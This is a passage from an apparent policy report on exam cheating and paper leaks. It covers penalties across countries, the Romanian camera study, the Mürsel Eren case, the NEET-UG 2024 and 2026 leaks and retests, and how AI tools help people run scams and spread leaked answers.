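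| Photos of the exam paper on the candidate's phone | Use, if the times fit | Who received them |
| Invigilator's report | What the invigilator saw, such as writing after time | A second witness, video, rough work |
| Statistical flag | Nothing about one person | Seating plan, messages, a leaked file |
| AI-text detector score | Nothing about one person | Drafts, a conversation about the work |

South Korea makes possession an offence, so officials don't have to prove use. Jung (2026) reports in *AI glasses raise cheating fears ahead of CSAT, putting teachers under pressure* that a candidate who merely has smart glasses loses the result and can't sit the next year's exam. This makes cases easy to decide, but candidates who forgot they had the glasses get the same penalty as those who meant to cheat.

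Courts may reject a software score as the only evidence of cheating. Hürriyet Daily News' *Plagiarism detection alone insufficient for cheating accusation, court says* reports that a Turkish university suspended a student for a semester because software had found 56% of her exam paper similar to other texts. An Istanbul court annulled the suspension, noting that the invigilator had given no warning about cheating during the exam.

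### A result annulled for being too good

In 1997 a Turkish candidate who had failed the university entrance exam three times scored 493 points in its final stage, one of the highest results that year. The exam body annulled his result, though its letter to him didn't accuse him of cheating. Three professors had advised that his success was inexplicable given his earlier failures, and they reached the same conclusion about 18 other candidates.

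The candidate said he had studied hard on a private course and had sometimes come top in its mock exams. Turkey's highest administrative court rejected his challenges, the last by eight votes to seven. The government argued that past achievement is the most reliable guide to future success. That may be true on average, but a few people in any national exam will improve enormously.

In *Case of Mürsel Eren v. Turkey* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had denied Eren his right to education. It found no proof that he had cheated, and no legal basis for annulling a result because the candidate couldn't explain it. In a dissent available in the legal database Lexploria, one judge pointed out that Eren had not challenged the impartiality of the panel of professors who reviewed his result. But an impartial panel can still be wrong, and this one had no evidence beyond his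 marks.

A Turkish court quashed the annulment in 2007, but that decision became final only in December 2010, according to the Committee of Ministers' *Case of Mürsel Eren against Turkey* (2012). Daily Sabah's *A return to university 14-years later with ECHR ruling* (2011) reported that by March 2011 Eren was a third-year law student aged 38. South Korea's top tax accountant candidate also had a score that people found hard to believe, but he had cheated. Examiners can't tell these two cases apart from an improbable score alone, so such a score should lead only to an inquiry.

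### Penalties for candidates and for organisers

Most countries treat a candidate who cheats more leniently than the people who sell the answers.

| Country | Candidates | Organisers, officials and contractors |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Result void and a one-year ban; possible police complaint for obstructing official duties | The ministry's announced plans mainly concern candidates |
| India | The exam body's own rules | 5 to 10 years in prison; 7 to 10 for organised crime, with a fine of at least 100 million rupees |
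| China | Result void; a ban of one to three years for receiving answers on a device | Up to 3 years in prison, or 3 to 7 in serious cases, including the gaokao |
| Nigeria | In the 2025 cases, a committee recommended void results, bans of one to three years and prosecution | Prosecution; closure of test centres promised |

South Korea's proposed maximum exam ban for cheating more than tripled in 17 days. On 30 October 2026, CNA's *South Korea seeks criminal charges, 3-year exam ban for cheating* (2026) reported that the government wanted a three-year ban. The education ministry didn't expect the change to be ready for that year's Suneung (EconoTimes, *South Korea Plans Criminal Complaints for Smart Glasses Exam Cheating*, 2026). On 16 November, the day after the tax accountant candidate confessed, the education minister spoke of three to ten years (Dunya News, *South Korea to inspect glasses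 worn by exam candidates*, 2026). That one confession doesn't show which penalty would have deterred him.

A ten-year ban would keep an 18-year-old out of the exam until 28. According to The Korea Times, the ministry has said it will examine each of the 2026 cases before deciding the punishment. The ministry should reserve long bans for proven use of a device, since officials caught only five people doing that. Missing a year is already a heavy penalty for leaving a phone in a pocket.

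Both houses of India's Parliament passed higher penalties for exam fraud on 29 and 30 July 2026, according to Vikaspedia, and the changes took effect the next day. The minimum prison term for an individual offender rose from three years to five, and the minimum fine for organised crime rose tenfold. A company that helps run the exam can be fined up to 50 million rupees, charged part of the exam's cost and banned from exam work for eight years. Its managers are also liable if they consented to the offence or connived in it.

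The heavier sentences should not apply to those accused over NEET-UG 2026, because India's constitution forbids a harsher penalty than the law allowed at the time of the offence. Uttar Pradesh (2024) has a separate law for its state exams. Candidates for academic and professional qualifications are exempt from its penalties, but if they cheat in a paper, examiners don't mark it.

India's new deadlines may matter more than the longer sentences. Investigators have two months to finish, and a special court has three months from the charge sheet to complete the trial. Even the very prominent NEET-UG 2026 case would have missed both deadlines. The CBI took about 11 weeks to file its charge sheet, and the trial was due to begin almost four months after that. Hurrying a trial also gives the defence less time, so it helps that two High Court judges must hear any appeal.

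Organising exam cheating has been a specific offence under China's Criminal Law since 2015. The same article covers people who supply equipment or sell questions and answers. It also criminalises impersonation, both for the impersonator and for the candidate who sent them. Nigeria has had an Examination Malpractices Act since 1999, which covers candidates as well as their helpers.

Jake Epelle, who chaired the Nigerian committee on the 2025 cases, promised on Channels Television that many test centres would close and lose their equipment, and that their owners would be jailed. He also urged JAMB to "name and shame" parents who pay for fraud. Naming a parent would usually identify the child, which would undermine the committee's preference for counselling under-18s. An exam body should not publish anything that identifies a minor, especially before an appeal is over.

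Convictions can take years. In November 2019, a special court in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh convicted 31 people over fraud in a 2013 police recruitment exam. Thirty received seven years in prison and one received ten.

### What cameras added to the threat of punishment in Romania

Criminologists generally find that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. A 10% chance of a one-year ban would therefore probably deter cheating more than a 1% chance of a ten-year ban, even though both average 0.1 years.

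The best evidence from exams is in *Fighting Corruption in Education* (Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut, 2017), which studies Romania's baccalaureate, the school-leaving exam that controls entry to university. Pupils commonly pooled money to bribe invigilators to ignore cheating. Richer families could also bribe markers privately. In 2010 investigators revealed that teachers had handed out batches of identical answers. At one school, police found 56 envelopes of cash with pupils' names on them.

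The government responded in 2011 by threatening corrupt teachers with dismissal and prison, and pupils with a ban of at least a year. Many teachers were already on trial, so people had reason to believe the threats. The ministry also asked for cameras in exam centres. That year 25 of the 42 counties installed them, while the other 17 said they lacked the money. Cameras became compulsory everywhere in 2012.

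The pass rate fell from 81.3% in 2009 to 48.2% in both 2011 and 2012. The campaign didn't cause all of this, because the exam had become harder to pass in 2010. It no longer counted an oral test that 99% of pupils passed, and it dropped an optional paper for which most had chosen physical education and usually got top marks.

To isolate the effect of the cameras, the researchers compared changes in counties with and without cameras, as in the Indonesian exam study, using results from 731,505 pupils. Cameras lowered the pass rate by 9.5 percentage points beyond any effect of the threats. They accounted for about 30% to 40% of the fall in marks on the written Romanian paper. Marks on the oral Romanian test, which no longer counted, didn't fall.

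Marks in the written paper also fell in counties without cameras, which suggests that the threats worked too. But the threats covered the whole country at once, so their effect is harder to measure. People in counties without cameras may also have thought they were more likely to be caught.

Neighbouring Moldova introduced the two measures separately. Its pass rate, previously above 90%, fell to 88.3% in 2012, when the government threatened harsher punishment, and to 68.3% in 2013, when cameras became compulsory. This comparison has no control group, and the threats were less believable than Romania's, but the results are consistent with the Romanian findings.

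Poorer pupils lost more from the cameras. Their pass rate fell by 14.3 percentage points, compared with 8.1 for other pupils, and the gap in marks remained when the researchers compared pupils of similar ability. Borcan and colleagues think the main reason is that poor pupils had benefited from the pooled bribes without paying. Once the cameras ended cheating in the hall, richer families could still bribe a marker. At one elite university, the admitted students who had sat the exam under cameras were 2.4 percentage points less likely to be poor.

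This is a poor argument for tolerating cheating. An earlier version of *Fighting Corruption in Education* found that ability predicted results better after the campaign, so the exam had become a better measure of ability. But a government that installs cameras should also protect marking from bribes and pay for extra teaching in poor schools.

The Romanian results apply most directly to cheating that involves corrupt invigilators or shared answers. Cameras would do much less to raise the risk of detection for someone using AI alone, because they rarely reveal smart glasses. If that risk stays near zero, even a ten-year ban may not deter many people.

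### Paying and protecting people who report cheating

Rewards for reporting cheating could raise the risk of detection without new equipment. *Korea's college entrance exam captures global interest again* (Han, 2026) reports that South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed considering rewards of 100 million won or more. This could work well against a ring, because any broker, driver or solver could claim the money and each would worry that another might claim it first. It would do little against a candidate who cheats alone with AI, because nobody else may know.

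A large reward also encourages weak accusations. With a reward of 100 million won, a report that has only a 1% chance of being right is still worth a million won on average. One online commenter quoted by Han expected "false accusation drama". An exam body could limit this by paying only after any appeal has failed, excluding candidates who sat the same exam, and punishing people who knowingly make false reports. It could also offer much more for exposing a ring than for reporting one candidate.

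Teachers and exam staff may need protection more than money, because they often have to report a colleague or their own employer. JCQ's *Public Interest Disclosure Act (Whistleblowing)* (2026) requires every school to have a policy for such reports. British law protects workers who report wrongdoing to their employer or to an official body such as Ofqual, but exam boards are not on the legal list of such bodies. A teacher who reports only to an exam board may therefore have less protection than they expect. JCQ also warns that a board may have to reveal an informant's identity, for example to the police.

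### When the cheating comes to light years later

Cheating may be discovered only after the candidate has earned a degree. In February 2017 India's Supreme Court upheld the cancellation of 634 medical students' admissions in Madhya Pradesh, some of them dating from 2008. The state's exam board had found that someone had rigged the roll numbers to seat weak candidates beside strong ones, and that many of these pairs gave the same wrong answers suspiciously often. The court rejected a judge's earlier proposal to let the students keep their degrees in return for five years of service to the country.

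Some of those students may have become competent doctors, since they also had to pass the medical school's own exams. But each had taken a place from somebody else. If degrees could not be revoked after graduation, a cheating ring could promise its customers that they only had to avoid detection for a few years.

Late accusations are also harder to defend against, because witnesses forget and honest candidates throw away their notes. An exam body should therefore withdraw a degree or licence only on strong evidence, such as payment records or proof that somebody altered the seating. It also has to keep answer sheets and seating plans long enough to use in late cases. Scanned copies take little space and can help clear an innocent person as well as expose a cheat.

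## Responding when a paper is said to have leaked

A claim that the paper has leaked puts every candidate's result in doubt, unlike a case against one candidate. The exam body may hear of the claim only hours before the exam. It has to find out whether the claim is true, then decide how many people must sit the exam again.

### Fake papers and fake officials

Most offers of leaked papers are scams. The NTA's head said in Prokerala's *June 21 NEET re-test* (2026) that before the NEET-UG retest on 21 June 2026, Telegram channels asked 14,000 to 25,000 rupees for the new paper, and sometimes as much as 1 million. He said that buyers got nothing, and that the scammers used buyers' admit cards and WhatsApp numbers to deceive the next student. *FPJ Accesses Re-NEET Paper Sale Advertisement On Telegram For ₹80,000* (Vishwakarma, 2026) describes another offer, which the newspaper could not authenticate.

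The price doesn't show whether an offer is real. The night before the May exam, a copy of the real leaked questions allegedly sold for 30,000 rupees, close to what the June scammers wanted. The scam needs few buyers. If a seller reaches 100,000 candidates and one in 1,000 pays 20,000 rupees, the seller collects 2 million rupees.

AI makes these scams easier to run and more convincing. A scammer who knows no physics can now produce a full paper in the style of the exam and in any of its languages. They can also give each buyer a different paper, so victims who compare copies find nothing in common. Published accounts of the June offers don't mention AI.

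In Nigeria, JAMB has reported a ring that used AI to create false identities and pictures of senior JAMB officials, according to the technology news site ITEdgeNews. The ring also forged identity cards and asked candidates and parents for money. JAMB said the scheme involved more than 100 candidates in 25 states, at least 83 of whom had paid. Buyers may find a fake official more convincing than a fake paper because they expect a real leak to come from an insider.

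JAMB's registrar said the families who paid "cannot be regarded as innocent" and planned to recommend cancelling the candidates' registrations. The families had tried to buy illicit help, but buyers are often the first to see a new scam or a real leak, and they will keep quiet if reporting it means being barred from the exam. It would be better to let anyone who reports an offer before the exam and hands over the file still take it.

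### When a denial is wrong

On 30 April 2026, three days before the first NEET-UG sitting, the NTA denied that the paper had leaked and said it had delivered all the papers securely (Paul, 2026, *NEET 2026*). Brokers handed over printed copies of the questions in Rajasthan the same day, according to the later charge sheet.

The posts the NTA was answering may well have been scams, and the official papers may have been transported securely, but an expert could still have copied the questions before printing. If 1,000 channels offer a paper and only one has it, an exam body that dismisses every offer as fake is right about 999 of them but misses the real leak.

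The NTA was just as categorical before the retest. On 6 June it said every circulating claim was fabricated, according to Prokerala's *'Ignore rumours'* (2026). No leak of the retest paper has been confirmed, so the denial was probably right this time, but candidates had little reason to trust it. The NTA could have said how many suspect files it had compared with the real paper and asked people to send in any others.

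The government went further and blocked all of Telegram. The company argued that the law allowed the government to block specific content but not a whole platform, according to The Week's *Delhi High Court seeks Centre’s response on Telegram ban* (2026). Telegram's founder said the block affected more than 150 million users, as reported in *Delhi HC Seeks Centre Reply on Telegram Suspension* (2026). That is about 75 users for every candidate who sat the retest.

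### How to check a suspected paper

To confirm a leak, the exam body has to establish that a file contains the real questions and that it existed before the exam. If someone sends in the file before the exam, the second point is settled, but only people cleared to see the paper can check the questions. Anyone can compare them once the exam is over, though by then it is hard to prove that the file existed beforehand.

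Scammers fake evidence of leaks. After NEET-UG 2024, a Telegram video appeared to show that the paper had leaked on 4 May, the day before the exam. Chandrachud wrote in the Supreme Court's judgment that investigators had found the images were doctored. The channel was created on 6 May and posted the paper on 7 May.

On 3 May 2026, the NTA found a similar video that showed the real paper in a chat dated 1 May. The NTA's head said someone had made the video using the question paper of a candidate in Kashmir. An edited Telegram message keeps its original date, so a screenshot is poor evidence of when a leak happened, even if every question in it is real.

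An exam body could get better evidence by opening an official address, several weeks before the exam, where people can send suspected leaks. Its server would record when each file arrived and calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. Two people cleared to see the exam paper would then compare it with the file, question by question, in a secure room. Neither should have written or translated any of the paper, because otherwise the person who leaked it might be asked to judge the leak.

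The checkers should count exact matches separately from questions that only share a topic. Suppose an honest guess paper has a 3% chance of containing a near-copy of any given exam question. In a 180-question exam, it would contain 5.4 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.3. Twenty near-copies would be more than six standard deviations above the average. (This treats the questions as independent, which they aren't quite, so the exam body should find the normal number by checking guess papers from past years.)

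Until the exam is over, the exam body should only acknowledge receipt when people send in supposedly leaked papers. If it told them which papers were fake, a cheating ring could submit dozens of guess papers and learn which one to study.

The exam body should afterwards publish its count of the questions that matched the alleged leak, because unofficial counts can be badly wrong. The Pioneer's *NEET-UG cancelled after paper leak* reported about 120 exact matches in chemistry, but the exam has only 45 chemistry questions. The News Minute gave about 120 as the total for the whole paper, which is at least possible.

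Identifying marks on each booklet can help expose a fake. Singh reported that when another video claimed the retest paper had leaked, the NTA pointed out that the image showed an ID, which it would use to find the candidate who had received that booklet in the exam. A scammer could use AI to change the ID, so it is evidence but not proof.

### Four possible responses

If the leak is real, the exam body has four main options. They differ mostly in how many honest candidates they affect.

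| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Let all results stand | Nobody can show that real questions were out before the exam | Undiscovered buyers keep their places |
| Void some results | Investigators can identify the people who benefited | They miss some buyers or accuse innocent people |
| Retest some centres or candidates | The problem is confined to known places | The two groups sit different papers |
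| Cancel for everyone | Copies have spread too far to trace | Every honest candidate pays for the fraud |

India offered a small retest in 2024 to make up for lost exam time rather than to respond to a leak. The NTA had given extra marks to 1,563 candidates who lost time during NEET-UG, and other candidates objected. It then withdrew the marks and let the 1,563 choose between a retest and their original score. The number of perfect scores in the whole exam fell from 67 to 61. This choice is fair to people who lost time through no fault of their own, but after a leak it would let anyone who bought the paper keep a score they got by cheating.

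An exam body could also drop the leaked questions and mark the rest, which might work if only ten had leaked. In 2026, by one count, 125 of the 180 questions had leaked, including all those on biology, so the NTA would have had to select future doctors using only the other 55. Candidates who had bought the leaked questions would also have had more time for those 55, because they already knew the other answers.

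### Why the Supreme Court refused a full retest in 2024

The petitioners in 2024 wanted the NTA to repeat the exam for all of its more than 2.3 million candidates. The court's decision depended on three questions:

1. Did the breach happen at a systemic level?
2. Did it affect the integrity of the whole exam?
3. Was it possible to separate the people who benefited from everyone else?

A retest is likely to be right if the breach affects the whole exam and nobody can separate the candidates who benefited from those who didn't. If the breach is confined to particular places and investigators can identify who benefited, a retest would needlessly punish honest candidates. To justify a retest, the evidence only has to show a real possibility of systemic cheating, even if it can't rule out every other explanation.

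The court decided that the 2024 leak didn't meet this test. Investigators had linked it to about 155 candidates in Hazaribagh and Patna, and the judges had seen no evidence that the paper had spread widely online. The judges warned that any candidate found to have benefited could lose their place, even after admissions had finished.

The exam results supported the decision, but less strongly than the judgment implies. In Hazaribagh, 126 of 2,733 candidates (4.6%) ranked high enough for one of the 108,000 medical places, down from 6.0% the year before. The NTA had withheld some suspects' results, which may have affected these figures. About 125 of the suspected beneficiaries had sat the exam there, so an undisputed leak had not visibly raised the city's success rate. Normal results in other cities were therefore good evidence against a huge leak, but weak evidence against another leak of this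 size.

The petitioners relied on the Supreme Court's decision to cancel the 2015 medical entrance exam. A ring had sent answers to candidates during that exam, using at least 300 vests fitted with tiny SIM cards. Police had identified 44 beneficiaries, but the ring had used 358 mobile numbers to send the answers, and a senior officer admitted that it might be impossible to find everyone. Voiding only 44 results would have left an unknown number of cheats with medical places. Chandrachud wrote that in 2024 there was no sign of such technology, a nationwide ring or a paper shared on social media before exam day, and that investigators could identify the cheats.

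### From complaint to cancellation in 2026

The NTA says it received a complaint about the guess paper on the evening of 7 May 2026, four days after the exam. It passed the matter to central agencies the next day. The exam-preparation site AglaSem reported that on 10 May the NTA was still saying the exam had taken place under full security. The NTA cancelled the exam on 12 May, with the government's approval.

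The first warning may have come earlier. According to NDTV, a student in Kerala sent the paper to his father, who ran a hostel in Sikar, Rajasthan, at about 11 pm on 2 May. The father complained to the local police and the NTA on 3 May, but it isn't clear whether he did so before the exam began at 2 pm. If he did, the NTA could have had a chance to postpone the exam, had there been an official address for such reports and somebody checking it. DT Next reports that the complaint came from a candidate who had received a copy, so it is also unclear who complained.

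This was the first time the NTA had cancelled the whole of NEET-UG since taking over the exam in 2019. The News Minute reported that the agency's head said anything less would signal that people trying to beat the system had succeeded. That is a poor reason by itself, since it would justify a retest after any leak, including the one in 2024.

The leak's spread is a much better reason to cancel the exam. Investigators had found a WhatsApp group whose members had paid for a file of more than 400 questions, and copies had allegedly reached several states. Reports of how long the material had circulated ranged from 42 hours to a month. Tracing the first buyers' payments would not have identified everyone they forwarded the file to. Under the court's test, the NTA was probably right to cancel.

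The NTA was also right to decide quickly. It cancelled the 2026 exam nine days after candidates sat it. The Supreme Court ruled on the 2024 exam after 79 days, in late July, when ordering a retest would have left very little time before courses began.

### What the retest cost

The NTA promised to refund the exam fee and charged nothing for the retest, so it had to run two exams without fee income from either. It also had to prepare the second in 37 days, rather than the usual five months or so. Air force planes helped carry the papers, and The Week's *CAPF, makeshift helipads* (2026) describes central police guarding the papers' route to about 551 cities. Candidates also paid for travel and food, which would total 3 billion rupees if each of the 2 million who came spent 1,500 rupees.

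About 205,000 fewer people sat the exam in June than in May, a fall of 9%. Some may have bought the leaked paper and seen no point in returning. Others may have accepted a place on another course or been unable to face another seven weeks of study. A students' federation asked for attendance data after the retest (Sen, 2026, *NEET-UG 2026 re-exam*). Comparing attendance at each centre with the May scores could help show who dropped out.

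The NTA cancelled the exam without announcing a new date. One candidate who had spent two years preparing told The News Minute that she didn't know when the retest or the results would come, and had already made other plans based on her marks. She had gone back to studying, but with less confidence.

Suicide among students preparing for India's entrance exams is a long-standing concern. A suicide usually has several causes, so the exam body can't simply be blamed for a death after a cancellation, but it should consider the risk when it announces that an exam is cancelled. The same message should give a new exam date, or at least a deadline for setting one, and the number of a staffed helpline. Schools and coaching centres should check on their students that day.

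Some honest candidates who earned a place in the first sitting in May will lose it in a June retest, even if the retest is perfectly fair. Suppose a candidate's score varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 20 marks, and their usual level is 20 marks above the cut-off for a place. They have an 84% chance of reaching the cut-off on any given day. So even if nobody had cheated, about one in six such candidates who earned a place in May would miss it in June. Others would be lucky and replace them, and the students selected would be equally good overall.

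The Supreme Court had named other harms when it refused the 2024 retest. It said that delaying admissions would eventually reduce the number of junior doctors available to treat patients, and that candidates from marginalised backgrounds would suffer most. Wealthier families can more easily pay for seven extra weeks of coaching.

The leak also had political consequences. Students protested in Delhi for a month, and the education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, resigned on 25 July, as Kumar (2026) reported in *Pradhan resigns as education minister*. Open Magazine's *Dharmendra Pradhan resigns as Education Minister over NEET-UG row* (2026) also mentions a 26-day hunger strike. The protesters were angry about the leak and other exam irregularities, so letting the results stand would probably not have prevented the unrest or the resignation.

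A rough calculation shows how serious a leak must be to justify a retest. Suppose a retest sets each of 2 million candidates back by the equivalent of two weeks, or 4 million weeks in total. If an honest candidate who loses a place to a cheat gets one the next year, they lose 52 weeks, so the retest is worthwhile only if it saves about 77,000 places, more than half of all the medical places in India. If they instead never become a doctor, and this is as bad as losing 20 years, saving about 3,800 places is enough. The calculation leaves out public trust and the risk that an uncorrected leak encourages the next cheating ring, both of which favour a retest. But it supports the court's view that a leak to 155 traceable people is not enough to justify one.

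### How fast copies spread, and what AI changes

The number of people with a copy of a leaked paper depends heavily on how long it has been circulating. Suppose ten people have the file at first and the number doubles at a steady rate.

| Time before the exam | Doubling every 6 hours | Doubling every 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 20 | 40 |
| 24 hours | 160 | 2,560 |
| 45 hours | about 1,800 | about 330,000 |

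These figures are only illustrative. Real leaks slow down, because sellers try to protect their price and run out of interested buyers. But the figures show why a paper stolen on exam morning may leave a list of suspects short enough to investigate, while one that has circulated for two days probably won't. The form of the leak matters too. In 2024 the ring sent the solved paper to two places in Patna and two in Hazaribagh, so investigators could ask who had been there, but nobody can list everyone who received a file that people forward from phone to phone.

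AI gives an exam body less time to contain a leak. If a cheating ring used to need three hours to solve a paper and type up the answers before selling them, and AI now does this in minutes, the answers can start to spread almost three hours earlier. In the faster example, this doubles the number of people who have them when the exam begins.

AI can also translate a leaked paper, so an exam body can no longer assume that a leak will stay within one language group. This makes it harder to defend limiting a retest to one or two states.

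AI answer keys could make it harder to answer the court's third question, whether anyone can separate the cheats from the rest. In an older Indian case, judges looked at the answer booklets from a centre where about 80% of candidates had passed, compared with 50% elsewhere, and found "remarkable agreement in the answers". A near-perfect AI key leaves few shared mistakes to find, so investigators would depend more on payments, phones and witnesses. If that evidence didn't identify the cheats, a leak that once led to a few hundred voided results could force a retest for everyone.

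Catching a leak before the exam is more valuable, because the exam body may still be able to switch papers. In 2024 the NTA had a second paper in another bank in every city. The thief left the strongroom more than four and a half hours before the exam, so an early warning might have allowed the NTA to use the other paper. An emergency switch at 4,750 centres would be risky, since twelve of them got the wrong paper even on a normal schedule. A switch would also have helped little in 2026, when a single expert could see all four final versions. An exam body that wants this option needs a reserve paper from a separate team, a rehearsal with its centres, and an official with authority to order the switch on exam morning.
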